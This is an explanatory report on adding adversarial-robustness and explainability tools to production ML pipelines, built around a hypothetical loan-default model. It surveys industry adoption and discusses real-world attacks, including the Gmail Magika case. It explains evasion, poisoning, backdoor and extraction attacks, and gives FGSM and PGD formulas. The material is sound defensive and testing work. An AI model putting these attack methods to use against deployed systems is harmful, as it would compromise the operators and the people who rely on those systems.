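# Integrating Adversarial Robustness and Explainability Tools into Production Machine Learning Pipelines

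## What are these tools, and what is a production pipeline?

Adversarial robustness tools are software libraries that attack a machine-learning model, for example by altering its inputs, and measure how well its predictions withstand the attacks. Some also help developers make the model more resistant. Explainability tools identify which parts of an input led a model to a prediction, or what drives its predictions in general. Researchers at universities and company laboratories described the best-known libraries of both kinds in papers between 2016 and 2021 and released the code as open source.

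A production pipeline is an automated series of steps that prepares data, trains, tests and releases a model, serves its predictions and monitors it. MLOps is the set of practices and software used to run these pipelines. Engineers adapted it from DevOps, the methods software companies use to release and operate ordinary programs. Integrating a robustness or explainability tool means running it as a regular step in the pipeline, where its result can stop a release or reach a customer.

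### One model, from data to retraining

A hypothetical lender uses a classifier to predict whether applicants for personal loans will default. The figures here are invented, but the arrangement is ordinary. The lender built the model with XGBoost, an open-source library. It consists of several hundred small gradient-boosted decision trees whose outputs add up to one score. The inputs, or features, include declared income, existing debt, time in the current job and the number of missed payments on the applicant's credit file. The output is a probability of default, and the lender declines anyone above 20%.

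Google Cloud's *MLOps*, a guide for engineers last reviewed in August 2024, divides the path of such a model into eight steps, from data extraction to monitoring. The lender's pipeline first pulls past loans and their outcomes from the databases, cleans them and splits them into training, validation and test sets. Before training, an automated check looks for missing columns or unexpected values, and halts the run if it finds any so that the data scientists can investigate. Training then fits the trees, and testing measures how well they predict the outcomes of loans not used in training. Google Cloud recommends comparing the new model with the one in service, and also checking its accuracy on separate segments, such as regions, because accuracy can improve on average but still differ widely between segments.

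A model that passes goes into the model registry, which stores each version with its test results and documents. The lender then uses the model for a small share of live applications (a canary release) before using it for the rest. Once released, the model runs as a service that receives applications from the lender's website and returns scores.

Monitoring comes next. Usually, as *An Efficient Model Maintenance Approach for MLOps* (2024) describes, a fall in performance below a set threshold triggers a response. A lender can't measure performance promptly, because it learns whether a loan has defaulted only months or years later. Bayram and Ahmed (2024) note in *Towards Trustworthy Machine Learning in Production*, a survey of robustness in MLOps, that true outcomes can be costly to collect or slow to arrive. The lender therefore also watches for drift, a change over time in the data the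 live model receives or in how the model behaves on it. In some designs mapped in *An Analysis of MLOps Architectures* (2024), a trigger component then requests retraining, and the pipeline trains and deploys a replacement automatically.

Many companies have no such chain. Google Cloud describes a "level 0", common among businesses that are beginning to apply machine learning, in which data scientists do every step by hand in notebooks (interactive documents for running code piece by piece) and pass the finished model to engineers. These businesses release a new version perhaps a couple of times a year, and nobody tracks the live predictions.

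### Attacks and how to measure them

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered to make a model get it wrong. The textbook case is a photograph with changes too small for a person to see. At the lender, it might be an application from someone who will default. The model scores the applicant at 23%, and the applicant then overstates their income and time in their job until the score drops to 19%.

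Let x be the original input, y its correct label, C the classifier and δ the change. Then x + δ is an adversarial example if C(x + δ) ≠ y and the size of δ is within a limit ε. This limit, called the perturbation budget, is the largest change the attacker may make in a test. Its meaning depends on the norm used to measure δ. The L0 norm counts the features that changed, the L2 norm is ordinary straight-line distance, and the L∞ norm is the largest change to any single feature.

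These measures come from work on images, where every feature is a pixel on the same scale, and they fit loan data badly. *Foolbox* (Rauber, Brendel and Bethge, 2017) divides each feature by its permitted range to make sizes comparable. If the lender accepts incomes from 0 to 200,000 dollars, an L∞ budget of 0.02 lets the attacker change income by up to 4,000 dollars. On a scale of 0 to 20 missed payments, the same budget allows a change of up to 0.4 of a payment, which cannot happen. Applicants also cannot normally edit their own credit files. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the US National Institute of Standards and Technology's taxonomy of attacks, reports a similar problem in cybersecurity, where methods built for continuous data produced inputs that could not exist.

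A budget is therefore only one part of a threat model, which states what an attacker wants, knows and can change. The lender might assume that the attacker wants approval, can change only the self-declared fields, and can submit applications and see the decisions but not the model's trees. Researchers call seeing a model's outputs but not its internals black-box access. White-box access means full knowledge of the model, and testers often give it to their simulated attacker to see the worst case. According to Vassilev and colleagues, recent black-box techniques can evade a classifier, typically with fewer than 1,000 queries.

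Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that a model still classifies correctly after a stated attack. Suppose the lender's model classifies 8,600 of 10,000 test loans correctly, and an attack makes it misclassify 1,900 of those. Its accuracy is 86% and its robust accuracy is 67%. Robust accuracy must be reported with the attack and its budget to be meaningful. For example, *Technical Report on the CleverHans v2.1.0 Adversarial Examples Library* (Papernot, Faghri and colleagues, 2016) includes a sample report of 97.9% accuracy on a test set altered by the fast gradient sign method, a one-step attack, with a budget of 0.3.

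Rauber and colleagues prefer a different measure, the average size of the smallest change that fools the model:

R = average over x of ρ(x), where ρ(x) = min d(x, x + δ) such that x + δ is adversarial

Here d is the chosen distance. This measure does not require a budget fixed in advance, but finding the true minimum is nearly impossible in practice.

The two groups differ over how far to trust a good score. Papernot and colleagues argued that benchmarks are comparable only if everyone uses the same attack code, since high accuracy may reflect a weak implementation of the attack. They assured researchers that a high score obtained with their library corresponds to a robust model. Rauber and colleagues warned that attacks are heuristics and can fail even when the code is sound, so they advised running as many as possible and keeping the smallest change found. Later results support this warning.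 Vassilev and colleagues report that one research team circumvented 13 published defences by designing attacks for each one. Robust accuracy is best read as an upper limit, because a better attack within the same budget can only lower it.

IBM Research's *Adversarial Robustness Toolbox* page lists four threats: evasion, poisoning, extraction and inference. Evasion means altering the model's inputs. Poisoning means tampering with the training data. A dishonest broker could file sham loans and repay them promptly, so that the next retraining makes the model more likely to approve similar applications. In model extraction, the attacker copies a model by querying it. A rival might submit thousands of applications and fit its own decision trees to the answers. Inference attacks recover facts about the training data, such as whether it includes a named person's loan. Poisoning happens before or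 during training, while the other three attacks need only a model that is already running.

### Explanations

A feature attribution explains one prediction by giving each feature a number for its contribution. LIME and SHAP, the two most widely used methods, share their names with the libraries that compute them. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME, which fits a simple model to the classifier's behaviour near one input and takes the contributions from that model. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced SHAP, which uses Shapley values, a rule from game theory for dividing a payoff among players.

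If a model scores an applicant at 24% and the average applicant scores 12%, an attribution might show that missed payments add 9 points, existing debt adds 6, and a long time in the same job subtracts 3. These contributions add up to the full 12-point difference. *Captum* (Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues, 2020) calls this property completeness and notes that, for many methods, the quality of the result depends on the baseline, the reference input used to represent the absence of a feature. If the lender compared the applicant with a typical approved customer instead of the average applicant, every contribution could change even though the model had not.

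A counterfactual explanation describes a similar input that would have received a different prediction, such as "The model would have approved this loan if the applicant had owed 5,000 dollars less." *Alibi Explain* (Klaise, Van Looveren and colleagues, 2021) defines it as a synthetic instance close to the original with a different result, which is almost the definition of an adversarial example. The two differ in purpose and in the changes they permit, since advice to a loan applicant should include only changes the applicant can honestly make.

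Attributions and counterfactuals for one applicant are local explanations. A global explanation covers the model as a whole, for instance by ranking features by their influence on all decisions. *AI Explainability 360* (Arya, Bellamy and colleagues, 2021) describes how the explanation people need depends on their role. A rejected applicant wants reasons and a way to reverse the decision, a regulator wants to know how the whole system behaves, and a developer wants to find where the model's predictions are uncertain. Arya, Bellamy and colleagues also worked with a financial institution whose model-validation staff had reduced their needs to four questions. The staff wanted to know which features matter most in general, which features drove a particular decision, what smallest change would alter that decision, and whether similar inputs get the same decision. No single method in the paper's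 toolkit answered all four.

### The libraries

The Adversarial Robustness Toolbox (ART) has the widest scope of the toolkits on the attack side. *Adversarial Robustness Toolbox v1.0.0* (Nicolae, Sinn and colleagues, 2018) documents it. IBM moved ART to the Linux Foundation's AI arm in July 2020, and the project's page there lists 39 attack modules and 29 defence modules.

| Library | Origin | Purpose | Paper |
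|---|---|---|---|
| CleverHans | Pennsylvania State University, Google Brain and others | Reference versions of evasion attacks and adversarial training, for comparable benchmarks | Papernot and colleagues |
| Foolbox | University of Tübingen | Finds the smallest change that fools a model | Rauber and colleagues |
| ART | IBM Research | Attacks, defences and robustness measures, now for all four threats | Nicolae and colleagues |
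| LIME | University of Washington | Local explanations of any classifier | Ribeiro and colleagues |
| SHAP | University of Washington | Feature attributions from Shapley values | Lundberg and Lee |
| AI Explainability 360 | IBM Research | Many kinds of explanation, for different audiences | Arya and colleagues |
| Captum | Facebook AI | Attributions for models built in PyTorch, a neural-network framework | Kokhlikyan and colleagues |
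| Alibi | Seldon Technologies | Local and global explanations, with links to model-serving platforms | Klaise and colleagues |

The libraries overlap. AI Explainability 360, for example, includes the original LIME and SHAP code alongside methods from IBM. For a company, the overlap matters less than which kinds of model each library accepts. The lender's model is not written in PyTorch, so the lender cannot use Captum. Many of the attacks in CleverHans and Foolbox follow the model's gradient, the direction in which a small change to the input changes the output fastest, and decision trees have no useful gradient. ART is the only one of the three attack libraries whose paper lists XGBoost as a supported framework, and even with ART the lender must choose attacks that work on trees or need only the model's outputs.

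### From the notebook to the pipeline

A research library is software written mainly for researchers to run and compare methods, usually from a notebook or script. Its typical user has a fixed dataset, full access to the model and no deadline. The report by Papernot and colleagues reflects that setting. It explains how to report a benchmark but leaves the test data and all preprocessing to the user. In a pipeline the data change with every run, so somebody has to write code that selects loans, converts them into the form the attack expects and turns the results back into plausible applications.

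The plainest difference is time. Kokhlikyan and colleagues measured how long Captum took to explain a prediction for one image by VGG19, a large network. Integrated Gradients, which adds up gradients along a path from the baseline to the input, took 41.62 seconds on one graphics processor and 15.06 seconds on eight, using 2,990 steps. Feature ablation, which removes parts of the input and measures how the output changes, took 140.4 seconds on one processor and 22.02 on eight. Those times are acceptable for research but too long for a website that owes an applicant an answer. The lender's model is far smaller, though, and Integrated Gradients would run faster with fewer steps.

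Access is another obstacle. Alibi's implementation of Kernel SHAP, the version of SHAP that works on any model, requires training data, so a live service that used it would have to hold a sample of past customers' records. White-box attacks need access to the model's internals, which a company may restrict to a few staff. A pipeline has to give an automated job this access, and also limit and log it.

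A release check, an automated test that can stop a model from being released, has to end in a pass or a fail. Foolbox returns adversarial inputs and their sizes, and SHAP returns a list of numbers, but neither library's paper gives a threshold for deciding which results pass.

Some research habits are also useful in production. Rauber and colleagues ask users to state the library version, the inputs, the attacks, any non-default settings, the criterion for success and the distance measure. A model registry should record much the same information. They also raise the version number whenever a change could affect benchmark results, so a company that stays on one version can compare this month's model with last month's.

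Some of the eight libraries are intended for more than research. Klaise and colleagues designed Alibi for production. It plugs into two serving platforms, Seldon Core and KFServing, and returns each explanation with a record of the settings that produced it, which can serve as an audit trail. Nicolae and colleagues address developers of live systems as well as researchers, as do Kokhlikyan and colleagues. These stated intentions are little evidence of how the software behaves under load.

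### Where each tool could run

*One Explanation Does Not Fit All* (Arya, Bellamy and colleagues, 2019) sorts explanation methods by their place in the modelling process, and attack tools can be sorted the same way. During data preparation, the lender could screen new loan records for poisoning and use a data explainer to pick out representative customers. ART's original poisoning filter would not help, because it examines a neural network's internal activations, which tree models don't have.

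At the training stage, a team can use adversarial training, in which the model learns from attacked inputs with their correct labels, or train a model simple enough to need no separate explainer. Vassilev and colleagues count adversarial training among the few defences that have held up, but it takes a lot of computation and usually reduces accuracy somewhat on ordinary inputs. The IBM team behind AI Explainability 360 tried a simple model in a contest that the credit-scoring company FICO held on home-equity loan applications. Their model had just two rules with three conditions each. It reached 72% accuracy, against about 74% for the best model of any kind, and won first place. This result comes from only one dataset, but the task is close to a lender's own, which suggests trying a simple model first.

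Testing is the natural place for evasion attacks, membership tests and global explanations, because the job can run for hours without keeping a customer waiting. Bayram and Ahmed recommend that validation data include adversarial attacks as well as outliers and shifted distributions. The registry would then store the robust accuracy with its threat model, and the release check would look it up.

The live service has to respond quickly, so only light work can run there. This includes local explanations, provided through an explain endpoint (an address on the service that returns an explanation of a prediction), and detectors that flag suspicious inputs as they arrive. Monitoring can run more slowly and check many applications for a shift in which features drive the decisions, or for a single account that sends thousands of near-identical queries. Designs of this kind are recent, at least for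 explanations. *Towards an MLOps Architecture for XAI in Industrial Applications* (2023) reported no earlier publication devoted to an MLOps architecture that supports explainable AI (XAI).

Retraining produces a different model, so the lender has to start the pipeline again. The old robust accuracy does not apply to the new model, and any stored explainer fitted to the old trees is out of date. The new training data also include loans that the previous model approved, including any approved because of an attacker's manipulation.

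## How widely are the tools used, and do the attacks they simulate occur?

Few companies seem to test their models against attacks routinely, and those that use explanation tools use them mainly for their own engineers. The evidence for both claims is thin. Most of it comes from interviews and questionnaires published between 2020 and 2023, in which researchers asked about security or explanations in general and seldom about particular libraries. Low use would matter less if nobody carried out the attacks, but there is a long-running dispute about how often they occur.

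### Testing against attacks

For *Adversarial Machine Learning - Industry Perspectives* (2020), Kumar, Nyström and colleagues, all at Microsoft, interviewed 28 organisations about how they protected their models. At each organisation, they spoke to the developer in charge of building models and the person responsible for securing the infrastructure. Eighteen of the organisations had more than 1,000 employees, and 22 worked in fields such as cybersecurity, healthcare, banking and government. The sample had no start-ups, and all the organisations had fairly mature machine learning.

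All 28 organisations said the security of their AI systems was important to the business, but only three said they secured those systems at the time. Twenty-two did not, and three government bodies gave no satisfactory answer. The paper's introduction says 25 of the 28 lacked the right tools, which does not match its table. Five organisations had working knowledge of adversarial machine learning, and six were ready to assign staff to it. One security analyst said the main threats were targeted phishing and malware, and that attacks on models looked "futuristic".

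Kumar and colleagues also asked each organisation which attack would hurt it most. Ten chose poisoning, six chose model stealing and only two chose adversarial examples. The published counts add up to 29, which does not match the number of organisations even though each had one vote. Small differences between the counts therefore mean little, but the gap between poisoning and adversarial examples is large. CleverHans and Foolbox, which were among the libraries that researchers had developed furthest, simulate adversarial examples and did not address poisoning.

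The paper mentions CleverHans and the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox as tools that could test a model while it runs, and expresses the hope that developers will build such tools into their automated release process, so integration was still a proposal in 2020. Organisations in security-sensitive fields were presumably more likely than most to protect their models, so the share in industry as a whole was probably even lower.

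Newer figures are available, but only on the broader question of whether organisations assess the security of AI tools before deploying them. The World Economic Forum's *Global Cybersecurity Outlook 2026*, published in January 2026, reported that 64% of respondents' organisations had a process for doing so, up from 37% a year earlier. *AI Security Priorities*, a July 2026 research agenda by Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026), still quotes the older figure. In the 2026 survey, 40% of organisations reviewed their tools periodically, 24% assessed them once, and about a third had no process. According to AB magazine, the 804 respondents came from 92 countries and included academics and members of civil society as well as executives.

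The rise is large, but it is weak evidence about robustness testing. The World Economic Forum's question was broad enough that a bank could truthfully answer yes if it checked where a chatbot supplier stores its data. The respondents' main worry about generative AI was leaked data, which a test of robust accuracy would not detect. The 64% is best read as a loose upper limit on the share of these organisations that attack their own models before release.

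Another way to judge use is by what common MLOps platforms offer. Bayram and Ahmed used official documentation to compare the built-in features of five: Amazon SageMaker, Microsoft Azure, Google's Vertex AI and the open-source platforms MLflow and TensorFlow Extended (TFX). All five supported continuous validation, versioning, monitoring and updating. All but MLflow detected anomalies in the data and shifts in its distribution. Only SageMaker detected concept drift, a change in the relation between the inputs and the correct answer.

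None of the twelve features in Bayram and Ahmed's comparison concerns adversarial attacks or explanations. The platforms may still have had such functions, since the reviewers may not have looked for them. Although Bayram and Ahmed recommend adversarial validation data in their survey of robustness in MLOps, they measured the platforms mostly by how they cope with accidental problems. They add that most platforms let developers deploy their own code. The lender could therefore run ART as a custom step, but its engineers would have to write and maintain it.

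### Who receives the explanations

Explanation tools had spread further by 2020, at least among companies with an interest in the subject. In *Explainable Machine Learning in Deployment*, Bhatt, Xiang and colleagues (2020) interviewed two groups, totalling about fifty people at about thirty organisations. The first group was some twenty data scientists in technology and finance whose teams did not use explanation tools. Fiddler Labs, which sells such tools, led those interviews. The second group was roughly thirty people at about twenty organisations, most of them members of the Partnership on AI, a non-profit that develops good practice for the field. About half of these organisations were companies, and the rest were academic or non-profit.

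In the second group, feature attribution was the most common technique and Shapley values were its most common form. The explanations usually went to the engineers who had built the model, who used them to check whether the important features made sense and to look for the causes of errors before release. Nobody in the group reported deploying global explanations, though some had researched them.

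Bhatt and colleagues list eight deployed uses of explanations. In five of them, the explanations went to machine-learning engineers, including those in quality assurance. In the other three, they went to loan officers, insurance risk analysts and content moderators. None went directly to the person the decision affected. For the hypothetical lender, this would mean that its staff see why the model scored an applicant at 24% but the applicant does not. In one of the eight uses, quality-assurance engineers used adversarial perturbation to examine an object detector, so at least one organisation was already using an attack technique as an explanation.

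The interviewees gave technical reasons for keeping explanations inside the company. Attributions often contradicted domain experts' beliefs because models pick up correlations with no causal basis. Some explanations were too slow to compute in real time, and some could help outsiders reconstruct private data. One research scientist said that senior managers had strongly promoted explainability, and the interviewers noted that it sometimes became a formality.

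These interviews show that companies used Shapley values in production before 2020 and what they used them for. They cannot show how common this was, because Bhatt and colleagues chose the second group for its experience with explanations. The first group had needs that the tools had not yet met. For example, its members wanted to know whether a drifting feature strongly influenced the model, and those in finance needed material for the internal audits that every model must pass.

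### Attacks that practitioners have met

Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2022), in *Machine Learning Security in Industry*, asked 139 practitioners whether anyone had ever circumvented their AI systems. Twenty-four (17.3%) said yes, but when asked for a description, most did not describe an identifiable attack on a model. Nine answers were empty or too vague to classify, six described data breaches, and four described ordinary security problems, such as intruders using the company's computers to mine cryptocurrency.

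Five of the 139 respondents (3.6%) described attacks on machine learning. Two described poisoning. In the clearer case, a partner firm's employees who labelled training data felt threatened by automation and stalled or sabotaged the work. Three described evasion, but only one reported a fairly clear case of deliberate evasion, in which job seekers sent masses of applications to find out what a recruitment system favoured. The other two reported image-recognition errors in autonomous vehicles and doubted that anyone had caused them on purpose.

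Participants described other incidents elsewhere in the questionnaire. One had seen users carry out black-box evasion by hand, submitting different comments to learn what would trigger the company's abuse and spam models and then sharing the results with others. Another described a flood of samples from one malware family that made a retrained model worse than its predecessor. The cause was a badly configured filter, although the incident looked like poisoning.

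Respondents who considered evasion irrelevant to them most often said that an attacker could not reach the inputs (11 replies) or that their use of the model ruled it out (10). Seven doubted that anyone would have a motive. Grosse and colleagues found that companies had more protective measures in place where people had encountered a circumvention or expected one. The measures they asked about included documentation and incident response plans, so companies with more measures had not necessarily run an attack library.

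All these respondents chose to take part. The researchers recruited first from their own contacts and then by sending direct messages to members of online communities, including one for the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox. Nine people looked at the questionnaire and declined because they felt they knew too little, had not encountered the topic or thought it irrelevant to their field. Such a sample can show that an attack has happened, what form it took and why people do or don't worry about it, but not what share of companies have suffered one.

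It is also unclear whether the result is too high or too low. People with an interest in attacks are more likely to answer the survey and to recognise an attack, which raises the count. But the result could be too low because one person refused to answer for confidentiality reasons, up to 35 respondents were academics without industry experience, and a successful evasion may leave no trace. Even if the sample were random, three cases among 139 people would be consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 0.4% to 6%.

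### Incident collections

Collecting incident reports avoids relying on who answers a survey, but the results still depend on what companies disclose. In *When Your AI Becomes a Target*, Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2024) combined earlier reports with new ones and found only 32 AI security incidents. Many resulted from neglecting ordinary good practice in security or privacy. The researchers thought access control might provide some protection against direct attacks on models. The paper also notes that published reports leave out crucial facts about the company and its application, so investigators often cannot tell what the attacker wanted or how to prevent a repeat.

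*Practice-Informed, Practice-Ready* (2024) proposes a standard form for incident reports. The form records the stage of the model's life at which the incident happened, the security measures in place and whether the attacker got round them. If companies filled in these fields, an analyst could tell a deliberate evasion from a model's failure on unfamiliar data. The experts whom Gekker and colleagues consulted ranked sharing threat and incident information as the second most important priority for AI security. Several of the agenda's authors disclose that they work for companies that sell security testing or monitoring, but a shared record would be just as useful to sceptics.

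The best-known public catalogue of attacks on AI systems is ATLAS, which the US non-profit MITRE maintains. It describes attack techniques and illustrates them with case studies. Kumar and colleagues had asked for such a catalogue in 2020, as an extension of the one security analysts already used for conventional attacks. ATLAS had 15 case studies in October 2021 (MITRE ATLAS, 2021) and 33 in September 2025 (MITRE ATLAS, *Updates*, 2025). The EC-Council, which certifies security professionals, has since put the number at 57.

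This growth is weak evidence of more attacks on conventional models. MITRE describes more than 20 new case studies as part of an expansion that covered language models and AI agents. Some case studies are also demonstrations by researchers rather than criminal attacks. Since September 2025, MITRE has graded techniques in the catalogue's data by the evidence for their use, with "feasible" meaning that a technique has worked in a research or academic setting. MITRE (2026) has since added a filter for these grades to the website, so a company can see which techniques have stronger evidence before deciding what to test.

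### How real attackers work

Phishing offers better evidence because phishers face machine-learning detectors every day. *Do Users fall for Real Adversarial Phishing?* (Draganovic, Dambra and colleagues, 2023) describes models that some security companies use to check whether a web page looks like a well-known brand's site. *Are Adversarial Phishing Webpages a Threat in Reality?* (Yuan, Hao and colleagues) cites analyses of real pages as evidence that criminals evade such detectors.

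In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2023) examined phishing pages that evade detection. The team included researchers from universities, Meta and the security firm Norton. They first searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported harms, and found no incident that stemmed from adversarial examples or the use of gradients. They then obtained data from a cybersecurity company whose phishing detector uses deep learning. In July 2022 alone, the detector was uncertain about about 9,000 samples, which experts had to sort by hand. Most were unlike anything in the training data. In a small subset of the rest, the researchers found evasion tricks known for decades. They published screenshots of 100 evasive pages with the paper.

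These pages are recorded attacks on a conventional model in operation, and they at least made the model uncertain. They are weaker evidence that attackers never use gradients, because the sample consisted of pages near the detector's decision boundary. If an attacker had used gradients and succeeded completely, the detector would have confidently passed the page as harmless, and no expert would have looked at it. In their conference talk, Apruzzese and colleagues answered the question of whether real attackers compute gradients with "We cannot prove it (yet)."

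They base their argument on attackers' effort as well as on the lack of incidents. Attackers pick the method that works with the least effort, but papers usually measure effort only by the number of queries. In a 2021 contest to get phishing pages past a black-box detector with as few queries as possible, the winning team needed 320 queries but submitted its solution last. The third-place team used 608 and submitted first. Both teams relied only on their knowledge of phishing. A criminal may well prefer the faster method, even though it ranks lower by query count.

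Real systems also have parts besides the model, and a library that attacks one isolated model does not test how those parts affect an attack. Apruzzese and colleagues describe Facebook's spam detection, which has several layers that mix machine learning with other techniques. The first layers block attacks at scale, including those that need many queries. Few events reach the deep-learning models at the bottom, and the system does not respond instantly, so a spammer cannot easily tell which change had an effect.

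Apruzzese and colleagues reviewed 1,549 papers published at four leading security conferences between 2019 and 2021 and found 88 on adversarial machine learning. Of these, 78 considered only deep learning, so little of the research applies to a lender that uses decision trees. Only three papers gave any cost in dollars, and none counted human effort.

*Security and Machine Learning in the Real World* (2020) had already found it unclear how the standard threat model, in which a tester alters items from a test set, applied to deployed systems. The doubts are stronger in network security. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) points out that outsiders cannot see an intrusion detector's gradients or query it. The features of network traffic also depend on one another, so an attacker cannot change one freely. The paper considers blind changes, which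 need neither queries nor knowledge of the model, the most practical attack. *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2023) extends the argument to models that change over time. If a pipeline retrains its model often, an attack designed for one version may not work on the next.

### What access outsiders have

Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues surveyed 271 practitioners between April and July 2023 for *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (2023). They asked what third parties could see or change in the practitioners' systems, and compared the answers with the assumptions in the research literature. About half of the respondents had models in production.

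The largest group, 32.8%, let outsiders submit inputs and see the outputs. The next largest, 25.1%, gave no access to data, inputs, outputs or model. Only 4.1% gave the access that white-box evasion requires, while 34.6% gave enough for a black-box attack. The lender belongs with the 34.6%, since anyone can apply on its website and learn the decision.

The researchers also compared the number of queries that attacks need with the number that companies allow. They took the figures for attacks from an earlier review of 11 papers on black-box evasion.

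| Queries open to outsiders | Evasion papers that need this many | Share of practitioners |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 36.5% |
| Fewer than 100 | 2 | 15.5% |
| 100 to 1,000 | 8 | 4.8% |
| 1,000 to 100,000 | 1 | 7.4% |
| More than 100,000 | 0 | 1.1% |
| Unlimited | – | 15.6% |
| No answer | – | 19.1% |

Grosse and colleagues conclude that researchers are often too generous to the attacker. Most of the evasion papers need between 100 and 1,000 queries, and few companies reported allowing a number in that range. This comparison overstates the mismatch, because an attack that needs 1,000 queries also works on a system that allows a million. The last three groups of companies, 24.1% of respondents combined, permitted at least 1,000 queries, which is enough for 10 of the 11 attacks.

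Attackers face difficulties besides query limits. *Do Not Overestimate Black-Box Attacks* notes that studies have reported success rates above 95% with fewer than 1,000 queries against image classifiers. The paper reports that attacks run directly against commercial cloud services were less effective, and it attributes the difference to common mistakes in earlier experiments. Vassilev and colleagues' figure of fewer than 1,000 queries is therefore a poor guide to how many an attacker would need against a particular live service.

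The results for poisoning are mixed. Of the respondents, 71.6% said that outsiders could not reach their training data, whereas most of the poisoning papers in the comparison assumed that an attacker could alter 10% to 30% of it. But some companies with closed data had collected much of it from public sources, where an attacker could tamper with it first. Also, 48.1% of respondents took models from third parties and trained them further. An attacker can plant a backdoor in such a model, so that a hidden pattern triggers a chosen output, without any access to the company that uses the model.

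Grosse and colleagues again recruited through contacts, social media and Slack groups, including groups for MLOps and MLOps security, so the sample has the same weakness as the 2022 survey's. Their margin of error of about 6% assumes a random sample, which this was not. Respondents also reported their own access practices, and the researchers acknowledge that the real exposure may be greater.

### The case for testing a stronger attacker

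Defenders of the tools reply that an attacker can compute gradients without any access to the target. In a transfer attack, the attacker builds adversarial examples on a substitute model and submits them to the real one. *Attacking Deep Networks with Surrogate-Based Adversarial Black-Box Methods Is Easy* assumes that different networks learn similar functions. Its short, simple algorithm uses a substitute's gradients to guide queries and achieved state-of-the-art results. If this holds in practice, gradient attacks can reach more than the 4.1% of companies open to white-box evasion.

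The reply is most convincing when the company has published its model. In *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System*, Nasr, Fratantonio and colleagues (2025) attacked Gmail's malware filter with Google's permission. The filter first compares each attachment with known malware. Magika, a model that works alongside older file-type detectors, then identifies the file's type, and the system sends the file to a scanner specialised in that type. Google had released Magika as open source with the same parameters as the Gmail version, so the researchers had white-box access to a production model without breaking into Google's systems.

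The researchers adapted Greedy Coordinate Gradient, an existing attack on language models. At each step, the attack uses the gradient to find promising replacements for individual bytes, tries a random batch of them and keeps the best. Magika reads at most 1,536 bytes of a file, and changing 13 was enough to make it misidentify the file type in 90% of cases. Gmail could then send a malicious document to a scanner meant for another type of file. The 90% figure is for Magika alone, and the researchers gave a proof of concept for the complete filter.

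Nasr and colleagues concede that attackers have very rarely used gradients to harm a production system, because easier methods usually exist. They argue that the gradient attack was easier in Gmail's case, because disguising malware from a specialised scanner is laborious. Their defence relies on keeping a small set of secrets from the attacker. Against it, even a well-resourced attacker who changed 50 bytes succeeded only 20% of the time. The attack was a demonstration, and no criminal is known to have used the method, but it exposed a real weakness and led Google to deploy the defence in Gmail.

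Assuming a strong attacker is also practical. The developer already has the model, so they can run a white-box test without setting a query budget or guessing what outsiders know. A test that assumed secrecy would no longer apply if the company published the model, opened an interface to partners or had the file stolen. Grosse and colleagues likewise advise against security assessments that depend on settings someone can change.

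Finding a weakness costs less than fixing it, and a company that fixed every weakness found in white-box tests would spend money on many that nobody would exploit. Apruzzese and colleagues see value in defences that stop only attackers with limited knowledge, because such attackers are more common.

The Gmail case is only a partial guide for the lender. The lender's trees and past loans are private, so an outsider would have to build a substitute model from different data. The more likely attacker is an applicant or broker who tries a few versions of the declared income. The lender could first run the white-box test, using attacks that work on trees. It could then repeat each successful attack with a few dozen queries, changing only the self-declared fields, to see which weaknesses a real applicant could find.

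## How can a robustness test decide whether a model is released?

A team can use a robustness test to decide whether to release a model only if it has agreed beforehand which attacks count, which inputs to attack and what score is good enough. It also has to decide what happens when the test produces no score. *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* (2026), a review of published designs, describes a fail-closed pipeline that promotes a model only when the required evidence satisfies the rules. In such a pipeline, a robustness test that crashes or times out blocks the model, just as a bad score does.

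### Writing the threat model and wrapping the model

The lender first writes its threat model as settings for the test. The attacker, an applicant who will default, can overstate income by up to 10,000 dollars and time in the current job by up to a year, but can change nothing else. An applicant who will repay has no reason to trick the model into declining them, so the test uses only past loans that defaulted. Robust accuracy is the share of those loans that the model still declines after the attack.

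Suppose the lender also has a neural network that classifies photographs of payslips as genuine or altered. The attacker is a forger who can change every pixel slightly. This second model is a useful example because most attack algorithms were written for networks that process images.

An attack library needs a wrapper to query either model. The wrapper is a small piece of code that passes inputs to the model and returns class scores and, for some attacks, gradients. ApX, an online course, stresses that ART's wrapper must have the correct preprocessing steps and input range. Errors in these settings are easy to miss because the test still runs. The course's example uses a budget of 8/255, or about 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1. If the payslip photographs have pixel values from 0 to 255, a change of 0.03 is far less than one step of brightness, and the attack will almost always fail.

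Preprocessing outside the model causes a different problem with loan data. Suppose the pipeline computes the ratio of debt to income before it calls the tree model. A library that attacks only the tree model can lower the ratio and leave income untouched, which no applicant could do. The lender should therefore wrap every step from the application form to the score as one model and let the attack edit the form.

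*Landseer* (2026) describes a framework for combining defence tools in a pipeline. For each tool, the framework records the evidence that it works alone and the interface it needs in the pipeline. The lender could keep the same kind of record for its attack library.

### Two gradient attacks

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) changes the input in a single step. Captum's *Robustness*, the documentation for that library's attack functions, gives the formula:

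x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, x, y))

L is the loss, a number that grows as the model's output moves away from the correct label y, and θ stands for the model's parameters. The gradient ∇ₓ L is the rate at which the loss changes with each feature. The sign function keeps only the direction of that change, so every feature with a non-zero gradient moves by the full budget ε. If ε is 0.02 and the gradient is 0.9 for one pixel and −0.1 for another, the first becomes brighter by 0.02 and the second darker by 0.02. To push the model towards a particular wrong label, the attacker computes the loss for that label and subtracts the step instead of adding it.

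FGSM works best if the loss keeps rising in a straight line as far as the edge of the budget, which it often does not. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes smaller steps and recomputes the gradient after each one:

xₖ₊₁ = Π(xₖ + α · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, xₖ, y)))

Here α is the step size and k is the step number. Π is the projection, which moves any feature that has gone beyond the budget back to the edge. Testers often repeat the attack from several random points within the budget, because one starting point may lead to an adversarial example where another does not.

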